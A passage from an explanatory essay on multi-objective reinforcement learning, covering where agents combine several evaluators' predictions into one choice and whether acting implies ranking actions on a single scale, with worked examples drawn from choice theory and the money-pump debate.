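# Where agents with several evaluators combine them into a single choice

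## What does it mean to scalarize, and at which points can an agent do it?

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn to act from rewards, which are numbers that score what has just happened. Most of its theory assumes a single reward. But many agents, and perhaps animals, have to deal with several kinds of outcome at once, and some designs use a separate part of the agent, called an evaluator, to predict each kind, such as food, water or danger. An agent with three evaluators can still take only one action at a time, so at some point before it acts, it has to get from several numbers to one choice. The usual method is to scalarize, which means turning a list of numbers into a single number. The simplest way is to multiply each number by a weight and add the results. Critics object that an agent that settles on one action must have been ranking its actions on one scale all along,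 so its separate predictions are only a longer way of writing a single objective. Testing that objection requires knowing where in the agent the numbers are combined.

### One reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop, in which an agent uses its policy to choose an action in its current state, and the action leads to a new state and a reward. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and in current systems it is often a neural network. The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards over time, which may mean passing up a reward now for a bigger one later.

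That sum, counted from a given moment onwards, is the return. Because the future may have no end, theorists usually discount it: they multiply a reward that comes k steps later by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The return is then

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.8. An animal walks for one step and finds nothing, then eats berries worth 7.5 on the next step. Its return is 0 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 6.

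An agent learns its return too late to act on it, so it needs a prediction. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect, on average, from state s if it follows a given policy. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate how value differs from reward with a car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill. The reward is −1 at every step until the car reaches the goal, so it offers no guidance about where to go. The value depends on how much time the car still needs, so it differs from place to place. The action value Q(s, a), or Q-value, is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent with accurate action values can choose the action with the highest value.

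To learn these predictions the agent uses its mistakes. The prediction error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

the reward just received, plus the discounted prediction from the new state s′, minus the old prediction. The agent then shifts V(s) by a small fraction of δ. Many systems divide the work between a critic, which learns the values, and an actor, which holds the policy and picks the actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this division to a 1983 system by Barto and colleagues that learned to balance a pole, and sets out the modern version, in which one error trains both parts. If δ is positive, the action has turned out better than the critic predicted, and the update makes it more likely in future; if δ is negative, the update makes it less likely.

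### Several rewards

If the agent has a separate reward for each kind of outcome, it receives a reward vector at every step, such as (food, water, danger). Nearly everything above then becomes a list too: the return is a list of discounted sums, and V(s) is a list of predictions, as is Q(s, a) for each action. Each component has its own prediction error, which its evaluator can use to correct its prediction. In an actor-critic system, this means several critics, or one critic with several outputs. The policy does not become a list, because the actor still has to produce one action, whatever the critics predict.

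Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that two policies can always be compared from the same state if each has a single value, but not always if each has a list of values. One policy may be predicted to bring more food and the other less danger, in which case the predictions alone do not determine which is better. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front. To choose among them, an agent needs further information about priorities, which a scalarization function can supply.

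For example, an animal can go to a berry bush, go to a stream or stay in its burrow. It has separate evaluators for food, water and danger, with the following action values.

| Action | Food | Water | Danger | Total when hungry | Total when thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berry bush | 6 | 1 | −2 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Stream | 0 | 5 | −1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Burrow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Danger counts as a negative value, so −2 is worse than −1. No action dominates another, because the bush is best for food, the stream for water and the burrow for safety. When the animal is hungry, its weights for food, water and danger are (1, 0.5, 1), and the bush has the highest total, 1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 4.5. When it is thirsty, the nine predictions stay the same but the weights change to (0.3, 1, 1), and the stream has the highest total, 4.

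Roijers and colleagues define weights so that they add up to 1, which these do not, but rescaling them doesn't change the order of the totals. Dividing the hungry weights by 2.5, for example, gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and totals of 1.8, 0.6 and 0, in the same order as before. The example also ignores that an action value assumes a certain way of behaving afterwards. An animal that has become thirsty may also change its later behavior, and some of the nine predictions would then need correcting.

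### Where the numbers meet

The earliest point at which to scalarize is before learning, when a designer can combine the reward components into one number so that the agent only ever learns one value. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers commonly do this. For a reservoir with a power plant, they might assign a large penalty to a flood, a positive reward to power output and a negative reward to every step in which farmers go short of water. They train the agent, look at how it behaves, adjust the numbers and repeat until the behaviour is acceptable. *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (Tajmajer, 2017) uses a cleaning robot to illustrate the information lost this way. With a single reward, the robot gets a negative number both when it hits a wall and when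 its battery runs down, and it can't tell from the number which of the two happened.

An agent can also combine its evaluators in the learning target, the figure towards which each evaluator moves its prediction. Each evaluator can keep its own reward, but the target also includes a prediction from the next state, and the designer must decide which action that prediction assumes. In Tajmajer's system, each network assumes the action that is best for its own outcome. For the animal one step before a spot with all three options, this rule would use 6 for food, 5 for water and 0 for danger, though no single action delivers all three. Alternatively, all three evaluators can assume the action with the highest weighted total. For the hungry animal that is the bush, and the figures become 6, 1 and −2. The weights then affect what each evaluator learns, although none of them learns a total.

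A third possibility is to combine the errors that train the policy, as Byrnes (2021) proposes in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*. Suppose the hungry animal has set off for the bush and predicts (6, 1, −2) for the trip. One step later it has received no reward, but it sees a fox and more berries than it expected, so it now predicts (10, 1.25, −5) from there. Discounted by 0.8, these predictions come to (8, 1, −4), so the errors are +2 for food, 0 for water and −2 for danger. Under the hungry weights, the errors add up to zero. The food and danger evaluators both correct their predictions, but the actor learns only from the total, so it doesn't change its policy.

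The table above shows scalarizing at choice, where the combination happens later. The agent learns a separate value for each component and adds the values up only when it compares actions to choose one. Roijers and colleagues found that most of the fixed-weight systems they surveyed worked this way, even though ordinary single-reward methods would have worked too. Peitz and Hotegni (2024), in *Multi-objective Deep Learning*, likewise report that many newer techniques apply a weighted sum to a vector of Q-values.

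Such a sum makes sense only if the components share a unit or the weights convert between units. Tajmajer's networks produce values on unrelated scales, so he first rescales each network's values so that its worst action scores 0 and its best scores 1. Rescaling the animal's predictions the same way gives (1, 0, 0) for food at the bush, stream and burrow, (0.2, 1, 0) for water and (0, 0.5, 1) for danger. With the hungry weights, the totals are now 1.1, 1 and 1. The bush still wins, but its lead over the stream has shrunk from three points to 0.1. Rescaling is therefore also a decision about priorities, which is easy to overlook.

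Some agents choose between the evaluators instead of computing a total. In the simplest version, winner-takes-all, the agent takes the action with the highest value from any single evaluator. Here the highest values are 6 from food for the bush, 5 from water for the stream and 0 from danger for the burrow, so the animal goes to the bush. W-learning, which Humphrys introduced in 1996, instead compares how much value each evaluator would lose if the agent didn't take that evaluator's best action. Food would lose 6, water at most 5 and danger at most 2, so the animal again goes to the bush.

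Roijers and colleagues report Russell and Zimdars's criticism that an action can never win these contests unless some evaluator ranks it first, however good a compromise it may be. A marsh with values (4, 4, −1), if added to the example, would have a weighted total of 5 when the animal is hungry and 4.2 when it is thirsty, the highest of any option in both cases. Neither contest would select it, because the bush has more food, the stream more water and the burrow less danger.

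Totals can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Tajmajer imagines his robot approaching a wall, where it can turn left, go straight or turn right. One network's rescaled values for these actions are (0, 0.6, 1) and the other's are (1, 0.5, 0). Either network alone would turn the robot away from the wall, but the values sum to (1, 1.1, 1), so the robot drives into the wall. He still sums the values, but first multiplies each network's values by a learned weight that rises when a reward or penalty for that network's objective is close. Near the wall, collision avoidance then counts for more than cleaning.

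The last place is outside the agent. The learning system can produce several policies, each with its list of predicted outcomes, and a person picks one. Roijers and colleagues mention a medical case in which a system learned several drug regimens from trial data, each with a different balance between symptom relief and side effects. A doctor was to choose among them for each patient.

How much it matters where an agent scalarizes depends on the scoring function. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) point out in *It's a matter of timescale* that if the function is a weighted sum with fixed weights, the same policy is optimal whether the agent scores each reward, each complete return or the average return. With other functions, the best policy may differ among these three cases.

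### One policy or several

A doctor can choose among drug regimes only if there are several policies to choose from, and researchers classify methods by how many policies they learn. A single-policy method learns one policy for one set of priorities. A multiple-policy method learns a set of policies that cover different trade-offs, so that someone can select one later. Peitz and Hotegni reduce the distinction to when and how someone sets the weights.

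Whether a method is single-policy or multiple-policy depends on how many policies it learns, not on how many evaluators it has. An animal that learns three separate values but always adds them using the weights for hunger is using a single-policy method. It would be a multiple-policy learner if it worked out in advance one policy for hungry days and another for thirsty days, with predictions for each.

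Roijers and colleagues say the choice of method depends on what is known at the time of learning. If the weights are known and fixed, one policy is enough. As an example of unknown weights, they describe a public transport system that has to balance travel time against pollution. The operator pays for pollution with credits whose price changes daily. Planning again every morning may take too long, so the operator can compute a set of policies once, with a best one for every possible price, and look up the right one when the price is known. In other cases, nobody can state the weights even when it is time to choose. For example, a new railway line might spoil a beautiful view, and committee members may find it much easier to pick from a list of actual plans than to say how many minutes of travel time the view is worth.

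Peitz and Hotegni think reinforcement learning is not meant for presenting a Pareto front to a human decision maker. The multiple-policy methods they survey mostly use a rule or a set of user-defined weights to select a policy while the agent is running. Roijers and colleagues, by contrast, treat human selection as one of the main reasons to have such methods. In either case, learning a set of policies takes more training than learning one, which is worthwhile only if the priorities are uncertain or likely to change.

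Keeping the evaluators separate also has a drawback, if only added complexity, but its advocates claim three benefits. The first is better credit assignment, or working out which states and actions led to which later rewards. Each evaluator can ignore whatever is irrelevant to its own outcome, and so may learn faster. The second is that a user, or the animal's own thirst, can change the weights after learning without the agent having to relearn everything. The third is legibility, because a person who asks why the agent preferred one action can look at the separate predictions and see which outcome made the difference.

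## Does choosing one action show that the agent ranks actions on one scale?

A critic can accept that an agent has separate evaluators and still deny that it has more than one objective, because it has to rank its actions to choose one. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, gave the best-known version of this view in his reward hypothesis, which treats every goal or purpose as the maximization of the expected sum of a single reward. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that after their 2015 talk on multi-objective reinforcement learning, Sutton stated that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton took a milder position in *Reward is Enough* (2021), accepting that an agent can have several objectives but writing that one scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them.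 They treated multi-objective learning as a specialized case of a more general problem. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar problem is the special case, because a single reward is a list with one entry.

Byrnes made the objection harder to answer in a comment on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert. If the agent computes a vector of values V and then applies a scalarization function S, he asked, isn't it doing ordinary single-objective learning with S(V) as the objective? S need not be a weighted sum. A critic can give the name S to whatever procedure leads from the predictions to an action, and claim that the agent maximizes it. Byrnes still saw a use for separate evaluators, because he thought a single objective could not provide legibility or let a person change the priorities while the agent is running.

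Smith agreed that he mostly had in mind a vector of learned Q-values and a function that combines them. But his agents combine the values when they select an action, not when they receive rewards or learn, so he would not call this single-objective learning with a complicated objective. He would accept that description if they combined the objectives in the reward. He also granted that whether to call his approach multi-objective learning is a semantic question.

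An agent that applies S at the last moment still ranks its actions by S, so Smith's point about where his agents scalarize is correct but doesn't answer the objection. Whether every agent with several evaluators must have such an S depends on what it means to rank actions on one scale.

### Three meanings of "one scale"

In its weakest sense, the objection is trivially true, because an observer can describe any single choice with a score. If the animal goes to the berry bush, the observer can write down 1 for the bush and 0 for the stream and the burrow, and the animal has then taken the action with the highest score. The observer can score a whole lifetime this way by giving a 1 to the action the animal took in each situation. The same method works for an agent that picks at random, and the observer can't fill in the scores for the next choice until the agent has made it.

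In a stronger sense, an agent ranks actions on one scale if a single ranking accounts for all its choices, whichever options are available. An observer can test this by fitting a ranking to past choices and checking whether it predicts new ones. In the strongest sense, the agent itself computes the ranking, or numbers that determine it, and acts on the result. Choices are only indirect evidence of this, because it is a claim about the agent's internal mechanism.

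Anyone can write down a score after the agent has chosen, which makes the objection sound undeniable. But the critic needs one of the stronger claims to show that separate predictions are just a longer way of writing a scalar objective.

### Choices from different menus

Economists call the preferences they infer from people's choices revealed preferences. The inference needs more than one choice. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, imagine an observer who knows only what someone picks from each subset, or menu, of a set of options. The natural first explanation is that the person ranks all the options in a single order and picks the highest-ranked one on each menu.

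Such an ordering exists only if the choices satisfy a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called property alpha. If an agent picks x from a menu, alpha requires it to pick x again when any of the other options are removed. For example, if the animal goes to the bush when the bush, the stream and the burrow are all available, it should still choose the bush over the stream when the burrow is blocked.

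*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) reports that Sen proved choices fit a preference relation exactly when they satisfy alpha and a second condition, gamma. Under gamma, an agent that would choose an option from each of two menus also chooses it from the two combined. If an agent always picks exactly one option, alpha implies gamma. When such an agent picks x from each menu and y from the combined menu, y must belong to at least one of the two original menus. Alpha requires the agent to pick y from that menu too, so y must be x.

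An agent that picks exactly one action from each menu therefore ranks its options on one scale if and only if its choices satisfy alpha. Say that x beats y if the agent picks x when only x and y are available, and suppose x beats y and y beats z. From the menu of all three, the agent can't pick y, because alpha would then require it to pick y over x, and it can't pick z, because alpha would require it to pick z over y. So it picks x, and by alpha x also beats z. The options therefore form a single order without cycles. Alpha also guarantees that the pick from any larger menu beats everything else on it, so the agent always picks the highest available option in that order. Conversely, an agent that follows a ranking satisfies alpha, since removing lower options doesn't change which one is on top. If there are finitely many options, an observer can number them from the bottom up, and the agent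 always takes the highest number available.

In practice, nobody sees a person's choices from every menu. *Supplement to Preferences* (Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff, 2022) describes the condition social scientists use instead, the strong axiom of revealed preference. The axiom requires that if a person picks X when Y is available, and on another occasion picks Y when Z is available, they never pick Z when X is available.

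### Three evaluators that vote

Suppose the animal has to choose among three sites, and its evaluators score them as follows. A higher number for safety means less danger.

| Site | Food | Water | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The food evaluator ranks the sites A > B > C, the water evaluator ranks them B > C > A, and the safety evaluator ranks them C > A > B. Between any two sites, the animal goes to the one that more evaluators score higher. A beats B on food and safety, B beats C on food and water, and C beats A on water and safety.

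When all three sites are available, a majority prefers some other site to each one, so the animal needs a further rule, such as going to the nearest. Whatever the rule, the animal violates alpha, which requires it to pick the same site again when only that site and one other are available. If it picks A from all three, it still picks C over A. If it picks B, it still picks A over B, and if it picks C, it still picks B over C. No single ranking fits these choices, although each evaluator ranks the sites consistently and the animal takes exactly one action every time.

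The cycle comes from the voting rule. If the animal instead added the three scores with equal weights, every site would get 6, and with any fixed order for breaking ties its choices would fit one ranking. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* mentions that social choice theory, which studies how groups combine individual rankings, includes a range of impossibility results about consistency, most prominently Arrow's. An agent whose evaluators vote faces the same difficulty.

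Kalai and colleagues allow several orderings for choices of this kind and require that at least one of them explain each choice. If the voting animal takes A from the full menu, two orderings are enough. The food evaluator's ordering explains the animal's choice from every menu except the pair of A and C, and the safety evaluator's ordering explains its choice from that pair.

A defender of the single scale can still try to redescribe the options. Sen gave the example of a diner who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. She takes the medium slice when there is a larger one and the small slice when there isn't, which violates alpha. But she is avoiding the largest slice on the table, and one ranking fits her choices again if the description of each option includes whether it is the largest. This redescription is reasonable because the added feature predicts which slice she will take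 from the next cake. For the voting animal that takes A from the full menu, the defender could treat "A when B is present" and "A when B is absent" as different options. But an observer who is free to divide options this way can fit a ranking to any choices, so the claim is again the trivial one about scores written down afterwards.

### Rules without a total

An agent can also make choices that fit one ranking without computing a total. Under a lexicographic rule, the agent compares actions on the most important component and looks at the next one only to break ties. A participant in the discussion under the essay by Smith and colleagues calls this approach truly multi-objective, because the agent compares the lists directly without aggregating them. That describes the mechanism correctly, but the rule still gives a complete order that doesn't depend on the menu, so the choices satisfy alpha.

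Whether such an order also corresponds to a score depends on how many options there are. Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no assignment of real numbers can reproduce a lexicographic order if the components vary continuously. Suppose some score did reproduce the order for pairs (safety, food), with safety first. At each safety level s, the option (s, 1) ranks above (s, 0), so some rational number lies between their scores. Both scores at a higher safety level are above both scores at a lower one, so each safety level would have a different rational number. This is impossible, because there are more real numbers than rational ones.

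This difficulty doesn't arise with finitely many options, because an observer can sort and number them. If safety and food take whole-number values and food runs from 0 to 10, the score 11 × safety + food ranks options by safety first and then by food, because one point of safety outweighs any difference in food. A computer stores its values with limited precision, so Debreu's result doesn't prevent a critic from scoring an actual machine's choices.

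The size of the weight can still matter to a designer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose that a shutdown instruction should have lexical priority over an AI system's tasks. If the instruction had any finite weight, a valuable enough task could outweigh it.

A thresholded lexicographic rule ignores differences in the first component above a threshold. Suppose the animal treats every danger value of −1 or better as equally safe, then compares options by food and water combined. The stream and the burrow are safe enough and the bush is not, so the animal ranks the stream first, the burrow second and the bush last, whichever options are available. Such rules can go wrong when outcomes depend on chance, but they still produce a single ranking.

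Suppose instead that the threshold depends on the alternatives, so the animal discards any action more than one point worse on danger than the safest one available. With all three options open, the burrow is safest at 0, so the animal discards the bush and picks the stream. If the burrow is blocked, the stream is safest at −1. The bush is now acceptable, and it wins with 7 points of food and water to the stream's 5. The animal picks the stream from the full menu but not from a smaller menu that contains it, so it violates alpha.

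An agent that fails alpha may still have a ranking but apply it imperfectly. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, gives a theory of satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. He obtains it by weakening the consistency condition between larger and smaller menus, and shows that this is equivalent to dropping the assumption that decision makers fully perceive their own preferences.

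Contests between evaluators divide in the same way. Winner-takes-all amounts to scoring each action by its highest component, which doesn't depend on the menu, so the critic has found an S. W-learning compares possible losses, which do depend on the menu. Suppose we add a salt flat with values (0, −3, −2) to the animal's choice of bush or stream. Food's largest possible loss is 6, but water's is 8, the difference between the stream and the salt flat, so the animal goes to the stream. Removing the salt flat, which no evaluator ranks first, reduces water's largest possible loss to 4, and the animal goes to the bush instead.

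Even a weighted sum can fail the test if the agent rescales its values first, as Tajmajer's robot does. With all three options open, the hungry animal chooses the bush, whose rescaled total is slightly higher than the stream's. If the burrow is blocked, the values for both water and danger rescale to 0 at the bush and 1 at the stream. The totals become 1 for the bush and 1.5 for the stream, so the animal goes to the stream. No single ranking fits both choices, even though the animal computes a total each time.

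### Options the agent cannot rank

Standard utility theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Robert Aumann, who developed a utility theory without this assumption in 1962, called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the standard theory's axioms (quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation*, 2026).

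In place of one utility function, an agent with incomplete preferences can have a set of them, U, and a rule of unanimity:

X is at least as good as Y if and only if u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every u in U.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that preferences over lotteries take this form, with expected utilities, if they satisfy all the standard axioms except possibly completeness. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (2006), Nau derives a related result in which the agent's probabilities may also be imprecise.

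Suppose the animal is both hungry and thirsty and has no settled way to weigh the two needs. It ranks one action above another only if its weights for hunger and its weights for thirst agree. Both sets of weights put the bush and the stream above the burrow, but the hunger weights favor the bush and the thirst weights favor the stream, so the animal ranks neither above the other.

The bush and the stream aren't equally good either. If they were, any improvement to the bush would make it the better option. But one more point of food raises the bush's total under the thirsty weights only from 0.8 to 1.1, still below the stream's 4, so the two sets of weights still rank the options differently. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls this the small improvement test, the traditional way to tell incommensurable options from equal ones. Wang argues that agents built as optimizers can't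 tell the two apart. A weighted sum always yields a winner or a tie, and a Pareto front would include both options whether they were equal or incommensurable.

An agent that can make the distinction has a reason to defer to someone else. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donor livers in the United States. Each policy ranks all the candidates, for example by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. But the researchers plotted the trade-offs and left the decision to policymakers, rather than ranking the policies on one scale.

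Deferring can't always be treated as one more action with a fixed score, as critics may suggest. Suppose the animal belongs to someone it can ask. When it can choose the bush, the stream or the burrow, it asks. If the stream dries up, it goes straight to the bush, even though it could still ask, because both sets of weights put the bush above the burrow. With fixed scores, asking would have to score higher than the bush in the first case and lower in the second.

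If the animal can't ask anyone, it has to pick. Thornley warns in *There are no coherence theorems* against inferring a preference, or even indifference, from such a pick, since an agent may choose arbitrarily between options it cannot rank. Suppose the animal chooses at random between the bush and the stream, and also between the improved bush and the stream, but always takes the improved bush over the ordinary one. If choosing at random meant that the options had equal scores, both bushes would have the same score as the stream, and the animal would have no reason to favor the improved one.

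Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between options she finds incomparable will look less than fully rational to a system that learns from her choices, since she may choose differently when the same pair comes up again. Developers who train language models on human comparisons usually require a choice between two answers, so their data can contain such reversals. However, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) show in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* that researchers with a suitable instrumental variable can reject the hypothesis that all consumers have complete preferences, even if they see only aggregate choices. They apply their methods to data from the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

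### Money pumps

Defenders of the single scale also argue that a trader can lead an agent without one through a series of exchanges that leaves it worse off. This argument, known as a money pump, differs from the one Byrnes raised because the people who make it accept that an agent can act without a single ranking. They claim only that a capable agent wouldn't.

The money-pump argument works well against the voting animal. Suppose the animal is at A and a trader offers to move it to C for a fee too small to change the evaluators' rankings. Two evaluators favor C, so the animal accepts. It then pays to move from C to B and from B to A, ending where it started after paying three fees. An agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, but Thornley notes that an agent with cyclic preferences must then choose against one of its strict preferences at some point.

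Incomplete preferences are harder to exploit. Let A be the bush, B the stream, and A− the same bush with one point less food. The animal prefers A to A− but can't rank B against either. It may swap A for B and then B for A−, leaving it worse off than when it started, but its preferences never require it to accept either swap. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option it ranks strictly below one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the animal would then refuse A−. This policy only settles choices between options the animal can't rank, so the animal never has to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

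The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends the money pump in a 2022 book, objects that an agent holding B has no reason to rule out A−, because A is no longer available and a rational agent should consider only the options that remain. Even if he is right about what rationality requires, a designer could still build an agent that remembers what it has turned down, so an agent need not have one ranking.

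Wentworth argued that a committee whose members can veto trades is safe from exploitation even though it has no single utility function. *Selection processes for subagents* summarizes that argument and gives the example of a competitive financial market. Later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell concluded that such a committee still misses certain gains. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it only if both prefer the new topping. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either.

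John and David can both gain from a contract in which John stops vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David stops vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and then get one offer, which is pepperoni with probability 3/4 and anchovy with probability 1/4. Without a contract, they end up with mushroom 1/8 of the time, pepperoni 3/8 and anchovy 1/2. If both give up their vetoes, they never end up with mushroom, but anchovy falls to 1/4. David's utilities are 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy, so his average falls from 2.375 to 2.25, and he wouldn't sign. If John still gives up his veto but a random draw binds David with probability 1/3, anchovy stays at 1/2 and pepperoni rises to 1/2, replacing mushroom, which both like less. David's average rises to 2.5. Wentworth and Lorell argue that committees have an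 incentive to make such contracts until one utility function can describe their joint preferences. They present this as an intuitive argument without full rigor, and it assumes that the members have the same beliefs about future offers.

Thornley replies in the discussion under *Why Not Subagents?* that the gain comes from a short-sighted veto rule. A pair that foresaw an offer of pepperoni after anchovy could accept the anchovy and then swap again, without a contract. Wentworth answers that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered. Thornley responds that an agent can treat an uncertain future trade as part of a lottery and never choose a lottery when a preferred one is available. He does concede that an agent with gaps in its preferences may have no reason to keep them. If it came to prefer one of two options that it can't currently rank, it would do nothing that it now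 objects to.

Another participant argues that an agent following Thornley's rule behaves like one with complete preferences. Thornley offers a counterexample: the agent swaps A for B, then B for A, and then refuses to swap A for an improved B. An agent with complete preferences would make the first two swaps only if it valued A and B equally, so it should accept the improved B. The participant replies that a utility maximizer that likes A best could make the same choices as a roundabout way of getting A. The participant is considering a single sequence of choices, which some utility function will always fit (the trivial claim again), while Thornley means the agent's choices across many situations, where the gaps in its preferences do make a difference.

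Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* formally distinguishes an agent whose preferences never force it into a sure loss from one that also never passes up a sure gain. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* centers on the same distinction, and one of its speakers holds that many real systems avoid money pumps but far fewer take every certain gain. Under Petersen's rule, the agent may follow any plan it now finds acceptable, unless that plan was previously worse than another plan it now finds acceptable. Petersen proves that this rule lets an agent with incomplete preferences meet both standards, even under uncertainty.

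The remaining worry is that such an agent will gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards one of them, anyone can predict where it will end up, but both plans were acceptable at the start. For agents that don't foresee all their choices, Petersen derives limits on how far their behavior can fill the gaps in their preferences, and it fills none of them if no new options appear. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule only moves the problem to the first step, when the agent settles on a plan. An agent that planned its whole life at once would indeed leave an observer little evidence of its gaps, but an observer who could return it to the start with the same options might see it choose a different plan.

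### Behavior and mechanism

Even if an agent's choices satisfy alpha on every menu, so that the critic can write down a score, many mechanisms would produce the same choices. If the hungry animal keeps its weights of 0.5 for water and 1 for danger but gives food a weight of w, the totals are 6w − 1.5 for the bush, 1.5 for the stream and 0 for the burrow. Every w above 0.5 therefore gives the order bush, stream, burrow. A lexicographic animal that puts food first and water second has the same order without computing a total, as does an animal that has memorized the order and predicts nothing. An observer who sees only their choices among these three options can't tell these animals apart.

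A single score can still describe an animal's choices when they depend on hunger or thirst. In Byrnes's model of the brain, a plan that involves eating gains points when the animal is hungry and loses points when it is nauseous, so the animal's choices from the same options change with its condition. If the critic includes that condition in its description of the state, one function of V and the condition describes all of these choices. This is as legitimate as redescribing the diner's slices, but it doesn't show that the animal learned a single value, or that it would learn as well if it had.

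Smith suggested in his exchange with Byrnes that the brain might not have a single mechanism for combining values. Some output wins in each context, but how it wins might differ between moving a limb, speaking and forming a long-term plan. Experiments are needed to tell whether competition between actions in the brain works this way, because one action could win with or without a single mechanism.

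The answer to Byrnes's question therefore depends on S. If S is fixed and scores each action without regard to the alternatives, the agent ranks its actions on one scale whenever it chooses, and the critic is right about its behavior. The agent still may not be doing ordinary single-objective learning, because when S is nonlinear, an agent that combines its rewards before learning can arrive at a different policy. If the evaluators vote, compare their possible losses or leave some pairs of actions unranked, there may be no such scale, even though the agent takes one action at a time.

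## Which parts of learning need a single number?

An agent that ranks its actions on one scale may still keep its evaluators separate until it chooses. It can learn to predict the results of a fixed policy without ever combining them. But to improve the policy, it needs a rule for cases where the evaluators favor different actions.

### Predicting the results of a fixed policy

Suppose an animal always behaves according to the same policy and only has to learn what that policy will bring. After each step from state s to state s′, it can correct each prediction separately:

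Vᵢ(s) ← Vᵢ(s) + α[rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)]

Here i stands for one kind of outcome, the expression in square brackets is the prediction error for that outcome, and α is the small fraction of the error by which the prediction moves. The method is called temporal-difference learning because it corrects a prediction by its difference from a later one. The update for food contains the food reward and two food predictions, but nothing about water or danger. Water and danger can't affect the update through the choice of action either, because the policy is fixed.

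For example, the animal might predict (4, 2, −1) for food, water and danger. It takes a step, drinks a little for a reward of (0, 1, 0), and predicts (5, 0, −2) from its new position. If γ is 0.8, the targets are (4, 1, −1.6) and the errors are (0, −1, −0.6). If α is 0.1, the corrected predictions are (4, 1.9, −1.06). Multiplying every water reward by ten would change the animal's predictions for water but not for food or danger.

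In a neural network with several outputs, the evaluators usually share most of their parameters, so correcting the water prediction can also shift the food prediction. But the target for food still depends only on food. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes estimates that predicting 20 components instead of one would add only a few percent to the whole system's computation.

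The same update works for action values. The agent replaces Vᵢ(s) with Qᵢ(s, a) and Vᵢ(s′) with Qᵢ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action it takes next under its policy.

### Which action comes next?

An agent trying to improve its policy doesn't have a fixed a′ to put into the target. With a single reward, a common solution is Q-learning, which uses the action with the highest predicted value in the next state. If there are several rewards, the evaluators may disagree about which action that is.

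Such disagreements cause trouble in Q-decomposition, a simple design named by Russell and Zimdars (2003) in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each evaluator learns separately from its own reward and sends its Q-values for all possible actions to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. Sprague and Ballard published a method called GM-Sarsa, also in 2003, which Simpkins and Isbell (2019) describe as equivalent to Q-decomposition in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*.

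The simplest way to train the evaluators is to let each one run Q-learning on its own reward, but this can make the agent choose badly. Suppose an animal can either forage in a marsh now, for 0.7 units of food and 0.7 of water, or wait. Waiting yields nothing immediately but leads to a fork, where the left path gives 1 unit of food and no water, and the right path gives 1 unit of water and no food. There is no discounting, and food and water count equally.

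The food evaluator's target for waiting is calculated as if the animal will go left, and the water evaluator's as if it will go right, so each evaluator predicts 1. The arbitrator adds these predictions and scores waiting at 2, compared with 1.4 for the marsh. The animal therefore waits, but when it reaches the fork it gets a total of 1 whichever path it takes.

More experience doesn't correct the mistake, because each evaluator already accurately predicts what the animal could get if it always chose the best path for that one outcome. The arbitrator's mistake is to add predictions about two different futures, only one of which can happen. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem the "illusion of control", a term from Russell and Zimdars.

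Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, trace the overestimate to the order of two operations. Separate Q-learners each take a maximum, and the arbitrator then adds the results. A single learner with the summed reward would add first and then take the maximum. For any weights that aren't negative,

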